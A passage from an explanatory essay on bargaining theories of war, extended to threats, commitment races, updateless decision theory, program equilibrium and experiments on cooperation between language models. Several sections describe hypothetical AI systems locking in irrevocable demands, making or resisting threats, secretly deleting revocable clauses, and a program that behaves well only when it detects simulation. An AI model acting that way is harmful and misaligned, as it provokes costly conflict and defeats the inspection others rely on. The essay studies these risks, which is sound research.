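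If the government can revise its offers at any moment, the brief payment becomes worthless and the war can last very long. Suppose the discount rate is 3% a year, a weak group would take ten years to defeat on average, the government is 95% sure at the start that it faces a weak group, and a year of war wastes as much as it would take to buy off a strong group. Fearon's formulas then give an average war of 11 years and a maximum of 38. The longest war that Fearon and Jin report in their later model, where both sides keep any deal they accept, is under nine years. The ratchet effect could therefore explain some of the very long civil wars that private information alone does not explain.

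It also narrows the disagreement between Powell and those who think that sides fight to learn. The government in this model learns from fighting, but it has to fight only because it can't promise not to change its offers. Fearon concludes that one shouldn't distinguish too sharply between the two kinds of explanation.

The result depends on how the two sides bargain once the government knows whom it faces. Fearon mostly assumes that the government then gives the rebels the least they would accept. If a weak group could still expect a decent deal after revealing itself, or if a strong group could expect a much better one, the government could again use offers to tell them apart. With more types of group, some might settle early. Fearon finds that a group sure to be crushed at once would accept a small offer in the first period, and the war with the other types would go on as before.

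### How fighting can make a deal safe

In the ratchet model, a settlement becomes safe after enough fighting because the rebels have shown that they are probably strong. If the two sides have nothing to learn about each other, it's harder to see why fighting would help, since a year of war won't make the winning side more honest. Yet of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 that Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) count in *The Armed Peace*, 67 ended short of total military victory. They argue that an account of war based on broken promises is incomplete unless it also explains how those wars could end in a deal.

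Their own explanation concerns surprise attacks. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another sudden shift in power, because a side that waits lets its opponent strike first. When war would destroy a fifth of the prize, no division of it can keep both sides from attacking if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, each side owns some capital and both want a prize. In every round they can divide everything between them. Each then decides whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do. If neither attacks, the war is over. Otherwise they fight a battle in which both suffer losses, and with probability p one side collapses and the other takes whatever is left. Either side may collapse if both attacked, but a side that attacked alone cannot.

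Suppose each side owns 1,300, the prize is worth 400, a battle costs each side 50, and p is 0.2. With the prize, they have 3,000 in total, enough for thirty battles. An even split would give each side 1,500. A surprise attack is worth about 1,540 to the attacker, even if the victim then fights until one side collapses or runs out of resources. Neither can trust the other to keep the peace, so they fight.

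Each battle reduces what a surprise attack can win but uses up as many resources as the last one. After four battles, an attack is worth 1,301 and half of what remains is worth 1,300. After the fifth, an attack is worth 1,241 and half of what remains is worth 1,250, so peace is possible for the first time. In general, war is certain as long as p²(T − 1) + (1 − p)ᵀ is greater than 1, where T is the number of battles the remaining resources could sustain.

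Each side now has 1,250, less than the 1,300 it would have had if it had given up the prize at the start. There was also a 67% chance that one of them would collapse before this point. But giving up the prize wouldn't have brought peace, because the total would still have been 3,000 and at least one side would still have gained by attacking.

In the example, the victim of a surprise attack can threaten to fight to the end. Because both sides would rather settle after another battle or two, Leventoğlu and Slantchev don't find this threat believable. When they allow only threats that the two sides wouldn't agree to abandon, peace is possible only at particular moments in the war, and the sides may have to keep fighting until the next one.

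Fearon, discussing an earlier version of the paper, objects that its model assumes a lot about the technology of war. Surprise attacks must be able to win everything, and destruction must reduce what they would win. He adds that the model can't explain wars in which learning seems to have made a settlement possible. These objections are fair. The model also fits an armistice better than a capitulation, because peace in it depends on both sides remaining able to punish an attack, which a side that has handed over its weapons can't do.

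### A laboratory test

These arguments are hard to test separately using historical wars, because almost every war involves both private information and doubts about whether promises will be kept. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) separated the two in the laboratory by having pairs of players bargain as the leaders of countries A and B.

The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* describes a game in which player A first proposed how to divide a prize worth 10 points with player B. If B refused, they went to war as equals, and each got 5 points minus its cost of war. If B agreed, A became stronger, and a war would now give A 7 points and B 3, again minus costs. With enforcement, the computer held A to its first proposal. Without it, A could demand more, and B could then accept or fight. Some players knew their opponent's cost of war, and others knew only that it was between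 0 and 4. Players changed opponents after every round, and the computer randomly chose nine of the 17 rounds, for which they were paid 50 cents a point.

When each player loses 2 points by fighting and both know this, B gets 3 points from an early war and 1 from a late one. Without enforcement, A will eventually leave B only 1 point, so B should fight at once, and both end up with 3. With enforcement, A can ask for 7, and B has no reason to refuse the remaining 3. A therefore gets 4 points less when it cannot be held to its offer.

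The players' behaviour supported the theory of commitment problems. Quek found that they fought much more often without enforcement, and that private information made no significant difference. In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) reports that enforcement also reduced conflict in further experiments, whether it was external, arose within the game or was unintentional.

The finding about private information is weaker than it sounds. Without enforcement, the theory predicts certain war, so private information cannot make war more likely. With enforcement, a player A who knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 4 does best by demanding 6 or 7. The printed instructions give every player a cost of 2, and a B with that cost has no reason to refuse either demand. Players who followed the theory exactly would therefore not have fought in that treatment, even though A's demand looked risky.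 The players were also uncertain only about costs, and Fearon and Jin's model suggests that this kind of uncertainty causes very short wars anyway. The experiment is good evidence that unenforceable promises make people fight, but it provides little evidence about whether uncertainty over military strength does.

The stakes were a few dollars, and the players weren't national leaders. Quek argues that the experiment may understate the effect, because people are likely to be less trusting when a broken promise leads to deaths. A case study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War is consistent with the experiment's result. But leaders with lives at stake might also work harder to find guarantees, which the players without enforcement had no means of creating.

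## The view that an agent should refuse threats as a policy

An agent that concedes whenever conceding is better for it than fighting gives its opponents a reason to threaten it. Some decision theorists therefore think that an agent should refuse threats as a policy, even when refusing a particular threat leaves it worse off than giving in would. They mostly have in mind opponents that can predict what the agent will do, perhaps because they have read its program.

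The argument covers only threats in the narrow sense that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished from warnings in 1984. Someone who says "do this or I'll do that" gives a warning if following through would hurt only the listener, and makes a threat if it would hurt them both. In the running example, suppose each side holds 50 of the prize. War is worth 64 to the winning side, so it will attack unless it gets more. Its demand is a warning because attacking would not hurt it. If the losing side refuses on principle, it ends up in a war worth 16 to it.

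Now suppose the losing side holds 30 and the winning side 70. Attacking would cost the winning side 6. It could still demand another 12 and say that it will attack if refused, and that would be a threat. The payoffs are as follows, with the losing side's first:

| | Losing side gives in | Losing side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Winning side binds itself to attack if refused | 18 and 82 | 16 and 64 |
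| Winning side makes no threat | 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 |

If the winning side can't bind itself, the threat isn't subgame perfect, because after a refusal the winning side would rather keep its 70 than fight for 64. But it might hand the attack over to an automatic system and tell the losing side. The losing side would then get 18 by giving in and 16 by refusing, so it gives in. Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation mentions other ways threats become credible. A threatener can build a record of following through. People also often carry out threats at a loss, and AI systems that people supervise, or that learn among other agents, may do the same.

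The losing side can also bind itself to refuse threats. If the winning side knows that the losing side will refuse, it gets 64 from a binding threat and 70 from leaving the losing side alone, so it makes no threat and the losing side keeps its 30. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one with a threat and a concession and one with neither. If each side expects the outcome it prefers, the winning side threatens, the losing side refuses, and they fight.

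### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Refusing is easy to justify before a threat arrives but much harder afterwards, when the losing side must choose between getting 18 and getting 16. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses an agent whose source code a blackmailer has stolen. The blackmailer can work out from the code whether the agent would pay, and releases a virus only if it would, so an agent that would refuse avoids the blackmail. An agent that judges one act at a time would pay once the virus was out, but beforehand it would spend money to be able to bind itself to refuse.

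The paper recommends comparing whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation, and following the best one even in situations where that leaves the agent worse off. Decision theorists call this approach updateless because the agent picks its policy as if it hadn't yet learned which situation it is in. It is one of the two main ideas in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

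Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that a good predictor has also worked through, so choosing to refuse also settles what the predictor foresaw. In one example, a blackmailer sends Fiona a letter only after predicting that she'll pay, and once she gets it she will lose $1 million unless she pays $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. If Fiona is the kind of person who pays, she always gets a letter and loses $1,000, whereas if she's the kind who refuses, she gets one 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. She should therefore refuse even after getting the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer made a mistake and that refusing will lose her $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some readers to resist this conclusion.

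But if the blackmailer's error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs Fiona more than $1,000 on average, and she should pay. Few real blackmailers could predict people more accurately than that. In general, if an agent would lose c by giving in and h if the threat were carried out, and the threatener targets a refuser by mistake with probability e, refusing is the better policy when eh is less than c. In the running example, giving in leaves the losing side 12 worse off and war leaves it 14 worse off, so it should refuse unless the winning side would misjudge it more than 86% of the time. Refusal is a good policy when the demand is nearly as large as the threatened harm, but it becomes much riskier as the demand shrinks relative to the harm.

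Parfit agreed that it may be rational for a person who faces credible threats to turn himself into someone who ignores them, but he denied that this makes ignoring them rational. In his example, a man on a desert island enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself ignore threats, the bomber sees this, and the slave goes free. Later the bomber forgets about the change and demands a coconut under the same threat. The freed man refuses, and both die. Parfit thought this refusal was irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that one can't have the disposition to ignore threats without sometimes acting on it.

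This dispute may not matter much to people who design artificial agents. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that an agent that cares only about what its acts cause can still bind itself in advance to a policy that will sometimes hurt it. A designer who sided with Parfit could therefore build the same refusing agent. The choice of theory matters more for an agent that faces its first threat before anyone has settled its policy.

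Yudkowsky argues for refusal in a comment quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Yudkowsky adds a third option, a nuclear strike that makes each player lose 100. A player who plans to defect could then threaten to strike unless the other cooperates. Nobody would threaten a rock this way, because a rock can't respond. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats."

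An agent that refuses threats as a policy has to tell threats from offers. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could publicly change its goals so that it would strongly disfavor giving in to blackmail, and blackmailers would probably leave it alone. But blackmail is hard to define, and the system might still want to pay some of its enemies to become allies.

### Giving in some of the time

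Yudkowsky has also proposed a softer policy, under which an agent gives in often enough to avoid most fights but not often enough to make threats worthwhile. Suppose the responder in a $10 Ultimatum Game thinks that $5 each is fair. If the responder rejects anything less, the proposer does best by offering $5, but both get nothing whenever the proposer offers $4. The responder can do better by accepting $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it still gains nothing by keeping more than half. Similarly, the responder can accept $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9.

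The same method works for threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, the one who goes straight gets 5 and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each driver. If one driver instead commits to going straight and the other gives in with probability 0.97, the committed driver can expect 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 expected from the coin toss.

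| Response to a committed opponent | Responder expects | Opponent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always give in | −1 | 5 |
| Give in with probability 0.97 | −3.97 | 1.85 |
| Always refuse | −100 | −100 |

An opponent who knows that the responder will refuse even 3% of the time has no reason to commit. If one commits anyway, the responder loses about 4 on average, which is 3 more than if it always gave in but less than the 100 it would lose by always refusing.

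In general, suppose the opponent gets F from the fair deal, D if its demand succeeds and W if the two sides fight. Giving in with probability p makes the demand unprofitable if pD + (1 − p)W is less than F, which means that

p < (F − W)/(D − W).

The limit is high in Chicken, at 102/105 or about 0.971, because a crash would be a disaster for the opponent too. In the running example F is 70, D is 82 and W is 64, so the losing side can give in at most a third of the time. War would leave the winning side only 6 worse off, so the losing side has to fight often to cancel out a possible gain of 12. The softer policy is therefore most useful against a threatener with a lot to lose, and much less useful to a side that is clearly weaker.

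The agent also has to know its opponent's payoffs. If it knows nothing about them, the advice is simply to refuse. The calculation also assumes that each demand is final. Suppose the proposer in the Ultimatum Game can offer $1 first and, if the responder refuses, offer $5. The proposer then gets $9 about five times in nine and $5 otherwise, for an average of about $7.20. The responder could rule out any deal after a refusal, but it would then miss deals that became possible because one side had learned something. This is a serious limitation in war, where the sides make offers repeatedly and, if Wagner and Slantchev are right, can settle mainly because of what they learn between offers.

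### When the two sides disagree about fairness

Probabilistic concession needs a standard of fairness, and two reasonable agents may not share one. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that have each resolved to punish bullies heavily. One might count any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

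Both solutions are reasonable. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same proportion of the most it could gain. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 67 to the first and 33 to the second. If each system favours the solution that gives it more, the first demands 67 and the second demands 50, which adds up to 117, and each treats the other's demand as bullying.

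Clifton's agenda describes a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. If both agents use the same bargaining solution, they both prefer this to a plain contest of threats. The commitment fails if they use different solutions, or even if they use the same one but estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

Giving in some of the time makes such disagreements less destructive. If a fight would leave both with nothing, the second system can keep treating 50 as fair but accept 33 just under three quarters of the time. The two then fight about one time in four instead of always, which is still a high risk of war. The second system could also revise its idea of fairness after enough fights, but a stubborn opponent could use this to train it to expect less.

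In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested another procedure, which DiGiovanni discusses. Each side starts from the deal it thinks fair and makes a series of counteroffers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. The two eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but avoids a fight, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that a side may not want to take part if it expects the other to back down anyway, because it may worry that removing the danger of a costly conflict will embolden the other to demand more. The other side could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

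### Opponents that nothing deters

A refusal policy works by changing what opponents do, so it helps little against those who would make the same demand regardless. Suppose some drivers in Chicken can't be deterred and always go straight, while the rest go straight only if they gain by it and otherwise agree to the coin toss. A driver who always gives in gets −1 against every opponent. Always refusing does better than that only if fewer than 3% of opponents are undeterrable, while the 97% policy does better as long as fewer than about half are. An agent that can't rule out a few undeterrable opponents therefore has a strong reason to prefer the softer 97% policy.

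Some undeterrable opponents may have chosen to be that way. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* replies to Yudkowsky with the example of a threatener that attacks even "rocks", agents that don't respond to threats. It gains nothing from attacking a rock directly, but it wants to show its other victims that becoming one won't protect them. The threatener has thus made itself a rock that always attacks, and the post asks whether giving in might then be the sensible response.

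This is expensive for the threatener. With the payoffs above, a driver who always goes straight does worse than the coin toss if as few as 3% of the others never swerve. But it may expect its reputation to frighten those few into changing their policy, and its opponents may hope for the same from theirs. (How far reputation carries over from one opponent to the next is partly an empirical matter.)

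Supporters of refusal answer that an agent should look at why its opponent can't back down. Anyone should get out of the way of a boulder that is rolling downhill by accident. But if an opponent has made himself unable to back down because he expects others to yield, the agent should treat him like any other threatener. The same applies if someone else has deliberately put the opponent in that position, as when a company gives its complaints staff no authority to offer refunds. This seems right in principle, but it gives threateners a reason to make their inability to back down look accidental, and the agent has to work out who stands to benefit, possibly with very little time.

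### Commitment races

An agent that will never back down does well if others learn this before they commit themselves. Kokotajlo argues that this gives agents a reason to bind themselves as early as possible. The argument is about consequentialists, meaning agents that judge each act only by its expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. Two of them playing Chicken would race to throw out the steering wheel. An agent falls behind in this race by learning of its opponent's commitment before making its own, not simply by acting later, because once it knows of the commitment it will adapt.

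Both agents would gain if they thought for longer before committing, but each has reason to fear that the other won't wait. They may therefore commit while they know very little, and regret it later. Kokotajlo argues that AI systems may be more prone to this problem than people, among whom brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare today, because an AI system might make a lifelong commitment just by altering its code, might more easily convince others of it, and might be harder to retaliate against. But Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

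*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

For example, suppose the resource is worth 100. If both AIs wait, they split it evenly. If only one locks in its demand, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both lock in, they fight and get 20 each. An AI that thinks the other will lock in with probability q expects 60 − 40q from locking in and 50 − 10q from waiting, so it should lock in if q is less than a third. If each AI thinks the probability is a quarter, both lock in and get 20 each.

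A revocable demand can prevent a collision between incompatible demands, but the other AI can exploit it. Suppose each AI could demand 60 but drop to 40 if it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible demand. If the other AI can see this clause, it can safely lock in 60, leaving the first with 40. The first AI expects more than 40 from a firm demand as long as it thinks the chance of a collision is less than half. Two AIs with revocable demands would avoid a collision, but each would gain by deleting its own clause first, secretly or openly. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that AIs capable of revocable commitments might still choose unconditional ones.

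Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would race to commit first. If a responder accepts a 6–4 split slightly less than five times in six, the proposer gains nothing by demanding 6 instead of 5, however early it commits. Races would then happen only among agents that give in too readily to anyone who looks committed. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but isn't confident that people will build such agents. Developers looking for a theory of rationality to build in would probably find one of the standard ones, under which an agent gives in to a credible threat.

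### Bargaining without equilibrium

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes what agents might do before and during such a contest. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a program that determines what it will demand and what it will do if they can't agree. The program can depend on the other's program. For instance, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has committed to, and ends when their demands are compatible or when they have locked in incompatible ones.

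Most of the strategy comes before bargaining starts, when each AI can do one of three things at any time. It can commit to some limit on the program it will use, for example by handing later decisions to a successor. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other AI's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to make commitments.

Alice might close her channel if she wants to use a sophisticated program she can't yet commit to. In the meantime, Bob may be tempted to lock in a high demand, hoping she'll adapt to it. He has less reason to try this if he knows she isn't looking. But Bob may close his channel too, and then neither knows what the other is doing.

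The usual way to solve a bargaining model is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which requires each side to be right about what the other will do. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), argues against assuming that AIs would reach one. Bob could make his demand compatible with Alice's by reading her program before choosing his own. But Alice can include a clause that demands more from anyone who has read her program, since they are probably willing to adapt. Bob could instead choose his program without reading hers and have it lower his demand if the two clash. Alice can then demand more from programs that do this, which is the same problem that revocable demands have. If Bob foresees these clauses and is willing to risk a fight, he may commit without reading her program and without giving himself a way to back down.

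The two might still coordinate if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as determining the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that they can rely on this. Even two AIs that accept the same decision theory may model the situation differently or consider different evidence about each other.

So the agents have a reason to avoid the knowledge that would bring them to an equilibrium. In the 60% example, both AIs locked in because each put the chance of a clash at a quarter. Each calculated correctly, but from a wrong belief about the other.

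DiGiovanni argues that very capable agents may not become much better calibrated by studying each other's past behaviour, because most of this evidence would come from less important dealings and an AI may have changed its views about its opponents since then. An AI also can't safely predict a rival by asking what it would do in the rival's place, because there may be several kinds of rational agent that can each predict only their own kind. These are good reasons not to assume equilibrium, but they don't show that fights would be common, and DiGiovanni doesn't say that they would be.

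The model leaves out private information and the choices of the people who build the AIs. It has only two agents, so it doesn't directly cover reputation. Without an assumption like equilibrium, it can't be used to estimate how likely a fight is until someone specifies what the agents believe about each other. For now it is closer to a careful list of possible moves than to a predictive theory. That may be appropriate, given how little anyone knows about how such agents would reason.

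### What updatelessness leaves unsolved

An updateless agent can wait, learn whatever it likes, and then do what its earlier self would have wanted it to commit to, so it may seem to have no need to race to commit. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent one kind of disaster, in which an agent locks in a bad demand only because it hadn't thought of some obvious compromise. An updateless agent could take the compromise into account later. This assumes that the agent can really act this way when it matters and can prove to others that it will, and DiGiovanni considers both big assumptions.

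Refusing threats as a policy doesn't help when the demands conflict for strategic reasons. An updateless agent won't let its demand depend on its opponent's if that would weaken its position. When two such agents meet, neither adapts to the other, so they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will go straight if its initial beliefs make it confident enough that the other will swerve. Those beliefs may not match, so both may go straight.

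The argument for refusing threats can also justify committing to them. A target refuses because it expects threateners to see its policy and leave it alone, and a threatener can commit to its threat because it expects targets to see the commitment and give in. Each assumes that the other will respond to its policy, but does not respond to the other's. DiGiovanni makes the same point about a policy of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. That policy solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it or if opponents choose their best reply to it, but neither is certain.

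Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents don't have to be afraid of learning things. An agent that responds to each piece of news as its earlier self would have wanted can't be made worse off by the news, unless an opponent is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing. This seems correct, but what the earlier self would have wanted depends on its beliefs about its opponents, which may have been foolish. An agent that lets later evidence correct those beliefs risks opponents exploiting its willingness to adapt, while one that keeps them risks a fight it could have foreseen from the evidence. Nobody has found a general way to avoid both risks.

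There are still reasons to think most agents would end up near the fair policy. DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, and expects capable agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict. An agent that relies on its opponents giving in will also eventually meet one that refuses. But some AI systems may have little to lose, or care much less about the damage than people would. DiGiovanni therefore puts more hope in safe Pareto improvements, which would leave both sides at least as well off as they would otherwise be, whatever they had planned to demand.

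## The view that machines can bind themselves to surrender terms

The losing side in the running example fights because nothing stops the winning side from taking all 100 once the losing side has disarmed. But suppose a computer program makes the winning side's decisions, and the losing side can read the program beforehand. The losing side can then check what the program does to a disarmed opponent, and surrender only if the program keeps the terms. Research on games between programs suggests that machines could make believable promises this way where people can't.

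### Program games

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains the idea with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value, and if both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both clean their streets and get 30,000 instead of 40,000.

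In a program game, each fund hands the decision to a program that can read the other fund's program before acting. Suppose both submit a program that gives to the climate if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise cleans the streets. Both funds then get 40,000. A fund that submits anything else gets at most 30,000, because the other fund's program then cleans the streets. Neither fund gains by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces the outcome. Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004, though versions of the copy-matching program go back to the 1980s.

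Copy-matching is fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another inside it until one cooperates outright, after about 100 levels on average. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 1% of the time.

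Other programs look for proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots that can search far enough cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other's decision before making its own. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both DupocBots cooperate. It meets the theorem's condition because both programs would find a short enough proof of it, and would then cooperate.

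### A program that surrenders

A surrender program can work in much the same way. The version below covers both roles and sets the losing side's terms at 30.

```
If I am the losing side:
    Read the other side's program.
    Search for a proof, up to a maximum length, that
        it will leave me 30 after I disarm.
    If I find one, disarm.
    Otherwise, fight.
```

If I am the winning side:
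    If the other side disarms, leave it 30 and keep 70.
    Otherwise, fight.
```

When the program meets a copy of itself, the losing copy reads the second half, quickly finds its proof and disarms. The two sides get 30 and 70. The proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the winning copy's treatment of a disarmed opponent doesn't depend on any prediction about that opponent. It would need the theorem if the winning copy also kept shooting until it had proof that the surrender was real, because each copy's choice would then depend on the other's, as with two DupocBots.

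Now suppose the winning side's program would take all 100. Then there is no proof that it will leave 30, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. The losing side therefore fights and gets 16, while the winning side gets 64. The winning side would have kept 70 under the surrender terms, so whoever chose its program lost 6 by choosing one that takes everything. The ability to cheat hurt the winning side in the original example, and a readable program lets it give up that ability.

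If the losing side can't read the other program, its search runs out and it fights, even if the program would have kept the terms. Fighting such a program leaves the losing side 14 worse off and the winning side 6 worse off. But if losing sides were known to disarm anyway, winning sides could scramble their code and take 100. This is a reason to fight even when disarming has the higher expected payoff. For example, if 70% of unreadable programs would keep the terms, disarming would yield an average of 0.7 × 30 = 21, compared with 16 from fighting.

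So it matters what a program does when it finds no proof. DupocBot defects unless it finds proof that the other program will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by showing that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, however long they search. A losing side that disarmed unless it could prove the winner's bad faith would run a similar risk of being exploited.

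Escape clauses also make surrender terms harder to rely on. A winning side might want to keep the terms unless it finds proof that the surrender is a trick. If the surrender is honest, it finds no such proof and keeps the terms. But to rely on this, the losing side must prove that the winning side's search will fail, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the search. The losing side might therefore need to search much further than the winning side does, or else fight an opponent that would have kept the terms.

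Even if both sides can read each other's programs perfectly, that doesn't settle what the terms should be. Suitable programs could support any split that leaves the losing side with between 16 and 36. If the losing side uses its program to demand at least 30 and the winning side uses its program to offer only 20, they fight even though both would have kept their word, so the two sides may still end up in a commitment race. If both programs always fight, neither side gains by changing its program alone.

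### Revealing strength only to a program that can't exploit it

The surrender program assumes that both sides know the losing side's chances. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a country that wants to prove its army is strong but has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't guess which place to attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point, so even a strong country keeps them out. If the rival is confident enough that the army is weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country goes to war rather than accept it.

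Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side's program reveals its private information only to a program that will reveal its own in return and then carry out the agreed terms. Any other program receives no information and faces punishment.

In the running example, suppose the winning side thinks there is an 80% chance that the losing side's odds are 0.2 and a 20% chance that a hidden reserve raises them to 0.5. Fighting is worth 16 to a weak losing side and 40 to a strong one. If the winning side has to guess, it does best by offering 16, which is worth 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 40 = 75.2 to it and leads to war one time in five. An offer of 40 would always bring peace but leave the winning side only 60.

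Suppose instead that both programs commit to giving the losing side 18 if it reveals that it is weak and 42 if it reveals that it is strong. There is then no war, the winning side expects 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 58 = 77.2, and the losing side gets 2 more than it would by fighting, whether it is weak or strong. A strong losing side can show where its reserve is, because the winning side's program will give it 42 and leave the reserve alone. A weak one can admit its weakness without setting off the ratchet effect, because the program can't cut the 18 afterwards. The weak side would rather pass for strong and get 42, but it can't fake the evidence, and if it refuses to disclose, it gets a war worth 16 to it.

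DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem for any number of players. An outcome can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's private information and on chance, produces it.
- Each player, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it as hard as they could while keeping their secrets from it.

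The peaceful terms above meet both conditions. The theorem assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, that nobody can disclose anything false, and that everyone can use a trustworthy source of random numbers. The players must also be able to make both their actions and their disclosures depend on one another's commitments. Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can't verify one another's information. In that setting, the terms must not let any player gain by posing as a different type, which rules out terms like 18 and 42.

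The programs in the proof recognise only exact matches, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more robust one that simulates its opponents. Like Oesterheld's, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε, which a cheat can exploit. If the largest possible payoff is u, the cheat gains at most u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], or about 2 when u is 100 and ε is 0.01. The construction also prevents programs from detecting how deep in the simulation they are running, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real game.

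Sharing code may also let the other side read the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secret in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of the agents could do the inspecting, as in Clifton's earlier proposal, inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose. They regard all this as an ideal beyond the AI systems and human institutions of the time.

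### Contracts and mediators between language models

Recent experiments give language models simpler ways to bind themselves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and compared plain one-off games with games that had one of four added mechanisms:

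- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, under a published rule that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

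| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for instance, often failed to hand their decision to the mediator, which lowered mediation's average. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The models avoided it most reliably when they could agree on binding payments, which is encouraging for surrender by contract.

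However, the players in these games mostly had equal power. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) also tested unequal players in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each must use a chip of the same colour to enter a square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need to use their chips for each other's moves. On 40 of the 80 boards, only the red player could reach the goal without help.

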